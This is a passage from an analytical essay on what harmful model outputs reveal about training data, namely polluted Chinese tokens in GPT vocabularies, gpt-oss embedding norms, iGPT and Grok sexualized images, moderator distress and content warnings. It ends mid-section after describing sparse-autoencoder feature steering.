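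A commenter objected that anyone who looks through so many odd definitions can find a striking pattern. The commenter asked how many other points Watkins had tried, and wanted to see the boring results too. Watkins replied that this was a known danger with language models, but that hundreds of similar experiments had never produced such a concentration. Watkins also shared all the definitions from around the point and listed typical ones from elsewhere at distance 5, such as definitions about cloth, string and sharp instruments.

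The reply shows that Watkins wasn't hiding the dull results, but it also makes the cluster less impressive, because one unusual result in hundreds of experiments is not surprising. *Mapping the semantic void* charts every theme that came up more than five times in 6,000 random definitions, and none of them is sexual, so sexual definitions are probably rare. The 900 definitions from around one point don't change this, because neighboring points tend to get similar definitions, which makes the 900 closer to one observation than to 900 separate ones.

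Another commenter suggested that the vague definitions come from layer normalization, a step in which the model rescales its internal activity to a standard size. Suppose the inserted embedding is e multiplied by a factor s, and m is what the model adds to it while reading the prompt, including a marker that this is the word to define. Leaving out some details, rescaling gives, for large s,

(s·e + m) / ‖s·e + m‖ ≈ e/‖e‖ + m/(s‖e‖)

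where ‖e‖ is the length of e. The last term shrinks as s grows, so a very large embedding drowns out the marker. Later parts of the model then can't find the word they are supposed to define, and fall back on a generic definition. A very small embedding gives them almost nothing to define either, which would explain why GPT-J's answers are so similar at both extremes.

The commenter had not tested this idea. Watkins called it the best explanation so far, but came to doubt it after asking GPT-J to define an empty pair of quotation marks. GPT-J gave the usual definition about a member of a group, even though nobody had inserted an embedding. Someone with access to the base version of GPT-4 reported the same result. But these results fit the explanation rather well, because an empty string also gives the model nothing to define. The explanation doesn't cover the sexual cluster, which lay at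 a moderate distance.

Neither kind of definition is good evidence about GPT-J's training data. The research group EleutherAI trained GPT-J on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, so researchers could search it for similar passages. Even if they found some, they would still have to explain why this point led the model to produce text like them.

### Unusually large embeddings in gpt-oss

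In August 2025, OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The models' vocabulary of 201,088 tokens consists of GPT-4o's vocabulary plus some tokens for formatting chats.

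That vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases typical of pornographic and gambling websites. Their presence alone doesn't show that gpt-oss ever met them in training, since OpenAI had settled the vocabulary for an earlier model. The embeddings are more informative. In September 2025 an independent researcher measured the norm, or length, of each one:

‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e₂₈₈₀²)

About 936 tokens had norms close to 2. Nearly all were reserved tokens or bytes that don't occur in properly encoded text, so they show roughly what an embedding looks like when the model has never seen its token. English tokens such as "accordingly" and "code" were at the high end, with norms of about 212 to 247. The largest norms among tokens with non-English characters were about 195 to 214. Many of these tokens were Chinese phrases about pornography or gambling, and others were words in Abkhaz and Armenian.

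The researcher argues that an embedding norm of 200 suggests the phrase appeared in the model's training data. Training adjusts a token's embedding each time the token appears in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every step, so the embedding of a token that never appears should shrink.

Several commenters objected that many factors affect an embedding's norm. These include its starting values, whether the developer applied weight decay to embeddings (many don't), and whether the model uses the same embedding table to read tokens and to choose the next one. If it does, training keeps adjusting every token's embedding, even if the token never appears in the training data.

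The last objection doesn't apply, as one can work out from the model card. Two separate tables, each with 2,880 numbers per token, would contain

2 × 201,088 × 2,880 ≈ 1.16 billion

weights, and this is the figure OpenAI gives for both functions together. The card's account of training doesn't mention weight decay. But without it, the unseen tokens would simply have kept their small starting values, so the gap between 2 and 200 would still need explaining. The objections therefore matter more for claims about how often a phrase appeared than for whether it appeared at all.

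The researcher then tested whether five models, three versions of GPT-5 and the two gpt-oss models, could translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest norms into English and name their language. Each model had four attempts per token. Of the 49 tokens in the published table, the main GPT-5 model was right on every attempt for 18 and never right for 19. The larger gpt-oss model was never right for 26. Claude 4, which divides text into different tokens, always answered correctly, so the phrases themselves weren't too hard to translate.

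A correct answer is good evidence that the token appeared in training. A model receives the whole phrase as one token, without its individual characters, so it must have learned the meaning from examples. The researcher took the failures to mean that the other phrases probably weren't in the data. This is hard to reconcile with the first test, because all of these tokens had large norms. A large norm may not show that a token appeared in training, but it's more likely that a model can fail on tokens it was trained on, since a few appearances might change an embedding without teaching the model what the phrase means. The norms are useful for choosing which tokens to test, but the answers are better evidence.

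Even a correct answer shows only that the phrase was in the model's training data, not that a pornographic website was. Models tended to recognize phrases that had more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (rank correlation 0.448). Some of those results were spam, but others were lists of phrases for content filters to block, so a company could remove every pornographic page from its data and still train a model on these phrases. The correlation doesn't prove that GitHub was the source, because phrases that are common there may be common everywhere. Commenters pointed out that advertisements for pornographic sites also appear on hacked web pages and in the subtitles of pirated films.

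### What OpenAI says it removes

The results don't contradict OpenAI's account of its filtering. According to the *GPT-4o system card*, OpenAI uses classifiers to remove data that could contribute to harmful content or dangerous knowledge. The card's examples are sexual abuse of children, hateful content, violence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI mentions graphic sexual material only when describing the data for image generation. For gpt-oss, it reports filtering out harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, and reusing GPT-4o's filters for those weapons.

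None of these statements includes a promise to remove legal pornography or gambling advertisements from text, so whether the phrases count as contamination depends on what OpenAI meant to keep, which it hasn't disclosed. Some people who discussed the gpt-oss results took them as a sign that the filters need improvement. Others saw no reason for concern, and one argued that a model never trained on offensive language would be worse at recognizing it. OpenAI relies mainly on measures applied after the initial training, because filtering data can't deal with harms that depend on context.

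### Pornography and gambling in GPT's vocabulary

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the vocabulary itself. OpenAI builds its vocabularies with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and counts how often each pair of neighbors occurs in a sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. In English, it usually can't merge across spaces, so most tokens are words or parts of words. Chinese has no spaces between words, so an entire advertising phrase can become a token if it occurs often enough.

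The researchers define a polluted token as one whose content is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese. They divide these tokens into adult content, online gambling, unofficial online games, online video, and anomalous phrases that make little sense. Twelve native speakers labeled the tokens in GPT's vocabulary. When a phrase was unclear, they searched for it on Google in quotation marks and labeled it as adult or gambling content if at least three of the first five results were. One token, which literally means "green grass", is the name of pornographic software.

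The researchers trained a Chinese language model, GLM-4-32B, on these labels to classify tokens in other vocabularies automatically. The model receives a token, the category definitions and the top ten Google results, and outputs a category. The table shows how many tokens of three or more Chinese characters fell into the polluted categories in nine vocabularies, which belong to 23 models.

| Vocabulary | Adult | Gambling | All five categories | Share of long Chinese tokens |
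|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later GPT models | 219 | 459 | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 8 | 0 | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2, 2.5 and 3 | 1 | 13 | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM4 | 4 | 2 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 6 | 0 | 17 | 0.17% |
| MiniCPM | 0 | 2 | 6 | 5.77% |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 5.77% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Adult and gambling content together make up 40.9 percent of the long Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The paper's abstract instead gives "more than 23%", which probably comes from the detector's training set, where 23.3 percent of 3,920 labeled tokens were polluted. But that figure covers all five categories, and the set seems to include two-character tokens, which are more often ordinary words. The percentages in the table imply about 1,659 long tokens, while a picture of the labeling tool lists only 923.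 The exact share is therefore uncertain, but GPT-4o's vocabulary has 678 adult and gambling tokens, far more than any other vocabulary.

The detector classified the Chinese terms for "sex life" and "sexual disease" as adult content in DeepSeek's vocabulary, and the only token it flagged as polluted in Gemma's vocabulary means "of game". The real counts for these models are probably lower, so the contrast is, if anything, larger than reported.

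The absence of polluted tokens from the older GPT vocabulary may indicate clean training data, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. That vocabulary apparently had very few long Chinese tokens in which spam could appear. Llama 3's vocabulary includes 100,000 tokens from OpenAI's tokenizer software, apparently the same older vocabulary, and Llama 3's percentages imply only about 104 long Chinese tokens in total.

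### From a token's number to a share of the data

Byte-pair encoding gives each new token the next number, so a low number usually means that the token was frequent in the sample. Zhang and colleagues used this to estimate how much polluted text a closed dataset contains. They trained tokenizers on open datasets, counted how often each token occurred, and plotted frequency against token number on logarithmic scales. A line through the middle of the points gives

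F(i) = eᵃ × iᵇ

where i is the token's number, F(i) is its estimated frequency, and a and b come from the fit, with b negative. Two further lines mark a range that contains nearly all the points. To estimate how much of the Chinese text consists of a set of tokens, the researchers multiply each token's frequency by its length S(i), add up the results, and divide by the same sum for all Chinese tokens:

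share = Σ F(i)S(i) for the chosen tokens / Σ F(i)S(i) for all Chinese tokens

They tested the range on four open datasets, the Pile, C4, Dolma and ROOTS, after adding Chinese web pages to each. When they fitted the lines on one dataset and applied them to another, between 96 and 99.8 percent of the polluted tokens fell within the range, except when the target was Dolma, where between 60 and 69 percent did. A wide range makes high percentages easier to get, so this test doesn't show that an estimate for a single token is precise.

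A more demanding check used mC4, a large multilingual dataset. The method estimated that 3.13 percent of the Chinese text was polluted, while the researchers' own count was 2.14 percent. An estimate that is almost 50 percent too high is acceptable for deciding whether pollution is closer to 2 percent or 20 percent. The estimates for separate categories were less accurate.

The best-known estimate concerns a Japanese pornographic performer whose name is a token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, at a position near 186,000. From this position, the researchers estimated that the name made up 0.000085 percent of the text. They then looked at web pages that contain the name and measured how much of their text it accounts for. They don't print that figure, but their result implies about 0.017 percent. Dividing one by the other gives the share of pages related to the performer:

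0.000085% / 0.017% = 0.5%

The second step multiplies the first estimate by almost 6,000, so any error in the density of the name matters a lot. If the pages in OpenAI's sample repeated the name twice as often as the pages the researchers examined, the final estimate would be 0.25 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tested the figure by adding pages about the performer to the Pile until they made up 0.5 percent of the mixture, then training a new tokenizer. The name became a token near position 181,500, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Three shorter fragments of the name were also near their GPT-4o positions. Larger or smaller shares gave clearly different results.

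This test seems to measure a different quantity from the paper's estimate. The paper presents 0.5 percent as a share of GPT-4o's Chinese data, but the test used 0.5 percent of the Pile mixture, which is mostly English. If Chinese made up 5 percent of OpenAI's sample, 0.5 percent of the Chinese part would be 0.025 percent of the whole, a twentieth of the amount in the test. The estimate is better read as a sign that pages with the name were surprisingly common than as a measurement of their share.

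The paper also reports that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". The two tokens' numbers differ by less than 2 percent, so the formula for F(i) should give them nearly equal frequencies. The length factor, S(i), probably explains the reported ratio, because the name has five characters and the greeting has two, a factor of 2.5. If so, the name fills more of the text but doesn't appear much more often.

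The researchers replace one character of the performer's Chinese name with an asterisk, citing privacy. But they also print the name in English letters, the token's exact number and, in an appendix, the full Chinese name. They blur a photograph in one figure but link to the original. The masking therefore conceals very little. A rounded token number and the words "a performer" are enough to explain the method.

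### Why the vocabulary's data may differ from the model's

All these estimates describe the text a developer used to build the vocabulary, which can be quite different from the text used to train the model. Counting pairs in a complete training set takes a lot of computation, so developers often use a sample. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek trained its tokenizer on 24 gigabytes of text, and BLOOM's developers used a subset of their training data. Other developers, including those of Qwen and Llama, borrow tokens from existing vocabularies, and OpenAI has reused GPT-4o's vocabulary for several later models. A company may also filter the model's training data after building the vocabulary.

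The glitch tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which those models had rarely or never seen in training, show how large the difference can be. GPT-4o behaves similarly with polluted tokens, though less extremely. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it correctly explained 88 percent of normal Chinese tokens but only 44 percent of polluted ones, and repeated 96 percent of normal tokens but 54 percent of polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo repeated all of the same phrases, which its older vocabulary splits into smaller pieces.

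The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o saw the phrases during its initial training but not in the later stages that teach a model to answer questions. They give the example of a Chinese news page from mC4 that is mostly normal but has gambling terms at the top and bottom. One of these terms, which is also a GPT token, appears 67 times. Such repetition could make a phrase frequent enough to become a token while teaching a model almost nothing about the phrase's meaning.

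Alternatively, OpenAI may have removed much of the spam after building the vocabulary. The 0.5 percent would then describe the tokenizer's sample and could greatly overstate how much spam GPT-4o was trained on. The gpt-oss tests fit a mixture of the two explanations, since the models showed good knowledge of some phrases and none of others. Only OpenAI can check, by searching both the tokenizer's sample and GPT-4o's training data.

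The vocabulary still supports the firmest conclusion of the three cases. Byte-pair encoding adds a phrase only if it occurs often in the sample, and hundreds of long pornographic and gambling phrases became tokens, so the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary must have contained a lot of them. It is unclear whether the training data caused GPT-J's definitions at all.

### The 2026 audit of Chinese web text

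Some of the same researchers have since examined public datasets directly. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) take a small sample of a dataset, train a tokenizer on it, count the tokens and classify them with search results. They don't need a list of forbidden words, which would miss new phrases and spam made from harmless words. For example, the Chinese words for "Philippines" and "apply for a PhD" together form the name of a gambling brand. The classifier agreed with the experts' labels for 97.3 percent of the GPT tokens set aside for testing.

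The audit covers 11 open Chinese datasets. The share of polluted tokens ranges from 0.50 percent in WuDao, a cleaned collection, to 83.38 percent in OSCAR, which comes from the public web archive Common Crawl. Careful cleaning evidently helps, since it reduced the share in ChineseWebText from 2.35 to 0.50 percent.

These percentages exaggerate how much of the text is spam, because they count only tokens with at least three Chinese characters. Most ordinary Chinese words have one or two, whereas spam consists largely of long, repeated phrases. The audit's figure for mC4 is 25.41 percent, more than ten times the 2.14 percent that the 2025 paper reported as a share of all Chinese text. The different measures probably explain most of the gap, although the samples also differed. Likewise, the finding that 40.9 percent of GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens concern pornography or gambling doesn't show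 what share of its Chinese training data did.

The audit also counts some harmless material as pollution, such as the name of the game *Honor of Kings* and the phrase "watch online". But the differences between datasets are too large for these errors to explain. Adult content dominates in OSCAR, and gambling dominates in mC4. GPT-4o's vocabulary has about twice as many gambling tokens as adult ones, so it looks more like mC4 than OSCAR, but this is far too little evidence to show that OpenAI used mC4.

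Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to Common Crawl, using one crawl from each February. The polluted share of long Chinese tokens was 35 percent in 2021, 63 percent in 2023, 35 percent in 2024 and 80 percent in 2026. Between 2021 and 2026, gambling fell from 5.3 to 0.2 percent, while adult content rose from 25 to 69 percent. Vocabularies built in different years could therefore differ greatly, even if the developer used the same filters.

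The researchers found 106,671 different polluted tokens in the 11 open datasets, and 96 percent of them appeared in only one. Phrases unique to one dataset might in principle help outsiders identify which public datasets were used to build a vocabulary. The researchers didn't attempt this, but they released more than 630,000 tokens with examples of where they appear on the web, which would be a useful starting point. They handle names less carefully than in 2025, since one of their examples is the unmasked full name of another pornographic performer.

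### Gambling phrases in coding tools

In 2026 some of OpenAI's users began to see such phrases without looking for them. In January, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported in the forum post *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* that OpenAI's coding tool had inserted Chinese gambling terms into its messages and a file. The user noticed only because OpenAI had flagged one of the responses. Another post on OpenAI's forum, *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, describes the same kind of text in a working insurance application, where the model was supposed to be calling other software.

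Nobody has established the cause. *Is ChatGPT hacked?* reports that the problem could no longer be reproduced after two settings were removed, and a user replying to *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* suspected hallucination. The vocabulary may have made the error easier to make, because a model can output a phrase that has its own token by making one wrong choice instead of several in a row. But this would explain only how the model comes to output the phrases, and the forum posts add very little to what the vocabulary already shows about OpenAI's data.

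## Who is hurt by seeing the material, and whether warnings help

An output that proves little about a model's training data may not be worth printing if it harms people. Kirk and colleagues argue that the material harms the people it depicts, those who handle it and those who read the paper, but they did not measure the harm to any of these groups. Other researchers have measured some of it, mostly in people whose jobs involve looking at disturbing pictures. Psychologists have also run enough experiments on content warnings to show roughly what the warnings do.

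### The iGPT portraits

In 2021, Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan published a study of iGPT, an OpenAI model that completes partial pictures by predicting pixels, much as a language model predicts words. It had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, without seeing the labels people had attached to them. As MIT Technology Review (2021) reported, the study showed that a model can pick up stereotypes from pictures alone.

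The researchers gave iGPT portraits cropped just below the neck and let it draw the body. According to Leow (2021), who covered the study for a design website, iGPT put women in swimwear or low-cut tops 53 percent of the time and men in suits or other career clothing 42.5 percent of the time, while 7.5 percent of the men were shirtless or in revealing clothes. *Managing the risks of inevitably biased visual artificial intelligence systems*, the researchers' own summary for Brookings, gives these figures as 52, 42 and 7 percent.

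These figures would fit 40 pictures of each sex, with 21 of the women and 3 of the men in revealing clothes. 21 out of 40 is 52.5 percent, which would explain why one source has 52 and the other 53. If the pictures were independent, a gap that size would come up by chance less than once in 10,000 tries, but several completions of the same face would not be independent.

Caliskan, in *Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics* (2023), says the experiments used "synthetic image segments", so the faces used to calculate the percentages were probably computer-generated. But Steed and Caliskan also gave iGPT a photograph of a sitting member of the US Congress, and the model completed it with a bikini. They rightly warned that careless use of such a model "could produce fake, sexualized depictions of women", and their own example was one of these.

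Leow reports that the paper showed pixelated versions of the pictures. Pixelation hid the body but did little to protect the politician's privacy, because the headlines of both press articles identified the politician and mentioned the bikini. In Vice's *Sexist AI is even more sexist than we thought*, Steed said the study had two purposes, to raise awareness of the models' hazards and to give other people a tool for examining their own models. Using a famous face surely helped with publicity but added nothing to the tool, and any harm fell on the politician.

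The tool, called the image embedding association test, doesn't need to generate any pictures. It compares the embeddings of existing ones. For a photograph w and two sets of pictures, A and B, that stand for two concepts, it calculates

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test then compares the photographs of two social groups, X and Y:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

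A d of zero means the model associates both groups equally with the two concepts. Vice reports that in 8 of 15 tests, the models had biases similar to those psychologists have documented in people. Steed and Caliskan could have published these results and the clothing counts without printing a sexualized picture. Printed examples let readers judge what the researchers counted as a low-cut top, but completions of synthetic faces would do this just as well.

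### What the people depicted describe

The most direct testimony comes from women whose photographs strangers altered with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In a January 2026 AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, a university lecturer said of the experience, "Someone has hijacked your digital body." She wanted to hide at first and later felt rage. Another woman told the BBC, in an interview reported by Dawn, that an altered picture felt as violating as a real nude or bikini photograph would have.

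Both women knew that the pictures were fake. Labeling an image as synthetic in a paper can therefore prevent a false belief about the person without preventing the distress. These are only two accounts, though, and the women faced more than the pictures themselves. After one of them complained on X, other users asked Grok to make more. A pixelated figure in a technical paper reaches fewer people and doesn't usually come with taunts.

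Blurring a figure may also come too late to protect the person it shows. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) separates harms that depend on distributing a sexual image from an infringement of sexual privacy that occurs when somebody generates it. Most people would say that a hidden camera in a bedroom wrongs the person it films, even if that person never finds out. On this view, the nine celebrities in the CLIP inversion study had grounds for complaint as soon as the program began making explicit pictures from their names, whatever the paper printed. It is more plausible that nobody is hurt when a safety checker counts the files and a script deletes them before anyone sees them, but even then the researcher needs a reason to use real names.

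Telling people about harmful material that depicts them can help them. The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a think tank that studies disinformation, searched deepfake websites and found more than 35,000 mentions of nonconsensual intimate imagery depicting 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. Most of the imagery quickly came down as the researchers shared their findings with the members. A researcher whose model sexualizes a real person could likewise inform that person and the developer before publishing.

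Caliskan took more care in a later study of the image generator Stable Diffusion, written with Sourojit Ghosh. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023), they blurred or pixelated the sexualized figures because uploading such images, even for research, adds to the number online. That reason is much weaker now, because one more image in a paper makes no noticeable difference to the total. AFP cites a watchdog group's estimate that Grok generated about three million sexualized images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) sorts requests to Grok by type, and in 54.1 percent of the conversations it covers, the user wanted the subject in more revealing or fetishized clothes. A better reason for blurring is that a single image can still matter a great deal to the person in it.

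The harm to whole groups is harder to establish. Vinay Prabhu, who helped audit LAION-400M, told Vice that many researchers dismiss such findings and ask whether a generator's choice of clothes really matters, but that those researchers "are not the ones being erased". This is a fair point about who dismisses the problem, but it supports publishing the finding at least as much as hiding it. Kirk and colleagues support the claim that repeating harmful content spreads it by citing research in which people became more likely to accept false headlines after seeing them, even when they knew the headlines were false. A stereotype in a paper that criticizes it might have the same effect, but the comparison is loose because a headline makes a factual claim and a figure of a biased output usually doesn't.

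### Distress among moderators and red-teamers

The closest evidence about the people who do this work comes from studies of content moderators, who decide what an online platform should remove. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 166 moderators working for contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, along with 45 people in the United States. Some of the US group were moderators, and the rest were data labelers and technical-support workers who did not expect to see much graphic material.

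In both samples, about 26 percent of the moderators scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and between 42 and 49 percent scored above the cutoff for depression. Trained interviewers also assessed the American participants. The moderators' PTSD symptoms were 1.5 standard deviations more severe than the comparison group's, a very large difference, and the moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. The comparison group included data labelers, so labeling itself is unlikely to be the cause.

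The figure of eight is imprecise because the American sample was small. The groups may also have differed from the start. Moderators were about twice as likely to have ever had major depression, and some of those episodes could have come before the job. People knew before joining the international survey that it would ask about their mental health, which may have attracted those who were struggling. Still, earlier surveys by another team, summarized by Gauthier and colleagues, also found high rates of distress, and more distress among people with more exposure.

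Interpretability researchers usually see much less harmful material than content moderators do. Moderators assess roughly 700 to 2,000 difficult cases a day, so viewing all 2,700 celebrity images from the CLIP inversion study would be one to four days of a moderator's work. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025) reports that each decision takes about 10 to 30 seconds. At that rate, checking a random sample of 100 images would take 17 to 50 minutes. Moderators also see beheadings, torture and the abuse of real children, whereas the celebrity images that Kazemi's team described showed partial nudity.

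Since 2013, the diagnostic manual used by American psychiatrists has recognized repeated or extreme exposure at work to the details of traumatic events, including through electronic media, as a possible cause of PTSD. An image generated from noise doesn't record any event, so it is unclear whether it would count. The real photographs and passages that most strongly activate a feature might count, and labeling features can involve looking through many of them. Labeling violent features every day for a year is much more like a content moderator's job than running one inversion experiment is.

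Researchers can also be compared with red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) cites research in which red-teamers, moderators and data labelers faced similar psychological difficulties, but it argues mostly by analogy with moderators, police investigators and emergency workers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) identifies a risk that moderators don't share: a red-teamer plays a role, creates the distressing content together with the model, and succeeds by thinking of something worse. A researcher who steers a model toward a violent persona and converses with it is in the same position. Neither paper establishes how many red-teamers become ill, and the rates among moderators are a poor substitute.

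Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the amount of exposure alone doesn't determine the risk. Moderators who had a lower opinion of their workplace's culture were more depressed, and those who coped by avoiding their problems had worse symptoms of both PTSD and depression. Depressed people may judge their workplaces more harshly, so this doesn't prove that a better workplace would prevent depression. The findings still give some support to the advice that teams should talk regularly about what they are seeing, and to the worry about independent researchers who have nobody to talk to.

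### Whether blurring protects the person looking

Kirk and colleagues recommend blurring images or turning them gray, and cite two trials. However, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) review both trials in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* and describe the evidence as limited and mixed.

In a 2019 trial, working moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either grayscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two. Grayscale improved their positive mood, but blurring reduced it, apparently because the moderators found blurred images frustrating to work with. Neither change affected negative mood, though the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest effect. Because everyone saw the unaltered images first, the mood changes could also be due to something else that happened during those weeks.

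The other trial, from 2020, assigned mock moderators to six groups. People who could adjust the blur with a slider finished in a better mood than people who saw unblurred images, but people who saw a fixed blur did not. The benefit may therefore have come from having control, or from expecting the tool to help, rather than from seeing less.

Neither trial measured intrusive memories, the unwanted recollections that help sustain PTSD. Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that blurring might make these worse, because people imagine what they can't see. A viewer might mistake a blurred image of a sleeping person for a corpse, and the effort of imagining it could make the picture easier to recall later. Moderators report that blurring also reduces accuracy. A researcher can't judge whether a safety checker was right to flag an image if the blur hides the relevant part.

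Grayscale with a removable blur is therefore a reasonable default for a first look at images. The evidence doesn't support relying on either to make a large collection of disturbing images safe to view. Looking at fewer images is a surer way to reduce exposure. Kirk and colleagues propose printing harmful text in a gray font by analogy with these trials, but neither trial tested text.

### What content warnings do

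Psychologists have studied warnings more thoroughly. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined the results of all the experiments they could find. The table shows the effect sizes listed in Life in Mind's summary of the paper. The difference between the average warned and unwarned participant, in standard deviations, is d, and the interval is the range of values compatible with the data. The last column shows the percentage of unwarned people who score below the average warned person, assuming scores follow a bell curve, and would be 50% if warnings had no effect.

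| Outcome | d | Interval | Unwarned people below the warned average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction to the material | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 | 51% |
| Avoidance of the material | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 | 52% |
| Anxiety and other feelings before seeing it | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 | 67% |
| Comprehension | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 | 52% |

Warnings did not make the material less upsetting. The interval for their effect on emotional reactions is narrow enough to rule out more than a very small benefit, or much harm. Warnings did make people more uneasy beforehand, though the interval for that effect runs from almost nothing to large. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* notes that this unease showed up in heart rates as well as in what people reported.

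Most participants looked at the material despite the warning, which is more surprising because the usual argument for warnings is that they let people look away. In one study, participants choosing between articles were more likely to pick those with warnings. In a survey of students, *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (2024), 48 percent thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71 percent thought it would lead others to avoid it. The students predicted the unease more accurately, with 60 percent expecting a warning to make them feel worse before they saw the material.

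In 2022, before the meta-analysis, Kirk and colleagues wrote that the benefits of signposting harmful content "likely outweigh the risks". They cited one study as evidence of risk and none for the benefits. Their stated reason for putting a warning before the examples is to let readers decide whether to see them, and that choice can be worth offering even if few people use it. If they also meant that warnings reduce distress, the experiments contradict them. The drawback of a warning is a short period of unease. Their conclusion is still reasonable, but it now depends on how much one values the choice.

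Bridgland appears to take a similar position in practice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, Bridgland still gives warnings in class, but tells students that the warnings won't change their emotional reaction and encourages them to take steps to manage it.

### From films and texts to figures in a paper

Several differences make it hard to apply these results to a technical paper. The most important is how the meta-analysis defined a warning. According to The Mental Elf, a blog about mental health research, it included only warnings that the material might bring up memories or emotions connected with people's own past. It excluded general notices such as film ratings. The warning in the CLIP inversion paper, which mentions explicit images and language, is closer to a film rating. It may well cause less unease than the warnings in the experiments, but the meta-analysis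 can't show whether it does.

The material differs too. Psychologists choose films and passages that reliably upset people, so that there is distress for a warning to reduce. An inverted image is often small and distorted, and a viewer may struggle to make out a body in it, so it would probably upset most readers less, with or without a warning. A list of slurs may still strongly upset someone who has been called those names, and an average over all participants can hide a strong reaction in a few.

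Readers of a paper also have more freedom than the experiments' participants, who had volunteered for a study. Readers can skip an appendix and still follow the argument. They may also want to know about explicit figures for reasons unrelated to distress, such as reading on a train or projecting the paper in a seminar. Reviewers have less freedom, so their warning should ideally come with the invitation to review, while they can still decline.

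Where the explicit material is placed probably matters more than the warning itself. A warning on the first page, followed by explicit figures in the main text, requires readers to remember it and stop in time. The LAION-400M auditors put a blank page before their blurred images, which protects even readers who do nothing. An experiment that shows people a warning and then a film tests only the warning, not this kind of arrangement.

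Warnings may also lose their effect if they are overused. *Trigger warnings in medical student education* (2024), a review of the literature on medical teaching, found no agreement on which topics need a warning. It also reports the argument that people who see warnings everywhere will start to ignore them. This effect is predicted rather than measured, but the argument fits a paper whose only warning is a general phrase such as "may contain offensive content". A line that says which figures show nudity and which table prints slurs takes no more space and lets readers avoid them.

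## Whether publishing outputs, features and code helps misuse

A warning does not stop readers who want the material. How much a paper helps them depends on whether the researchers publish the harmful output, the internal feature behind it, or the code that reproduces it. It also depends on what they could do without the paper, since ordinary text and image generators already produce harmful material, and people can remove the safeguards from open ones.

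By that standard, publishing an offensive paragraph or picture barely helps misuse. Anyone can write a slur, and Grok's users easily got sexualized images. The exceptions are outputs that are harmful in themselves, such as instructions for a weapon, a stranger's phone number or a sexual image of a real person.

Code matters more when it accepts new inputs. The code for inverting CLIP works with any name, but someone who wanted fake sexual images of a person could get far more realistic ones from an ordinary image generator with much less effort. Steering code is potentially more useful because it changes a capable model's answers. But it needs a feature to work on, so the risk depends largely on which features researchers release and for which models.

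### Finding and strengthening a feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's public models. They recorded the model's activity x at its middle layer and trained a sparse autoencoder to approximate it as

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is a direction that stands for one feature, each f(x) measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training minimizes

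‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes an inaccurate approximation. The second penalizes feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each token with only a few features, and λ sets the size of this penalty. The largest version had 33,554,432 features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on a token.

The researchers didn't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so they had to search for interesting ones afterward. They gave Claude prompts about a topic, listed the features that responded most strongly, and discarded any that also responded to unrelated prompts. Labels written by Claude helped them see what each remaining feature was about. They also estimated how much each feature contributed to Claude's prediction of a particular next word.

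To strengthen a feature, they fixed its activity at c times m, the highest value they had seen in their data. They left alone the part of x that the autoencoder fails to capture, so the altered activity is

x' = x + (c·mᵢ − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

This is ordinary steering, except that the strength varies from token to token to keep the feature at the same level. The researchers typically tried values of c between −10 and 10. At extremes around 100, Claude usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

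### The hatred feature

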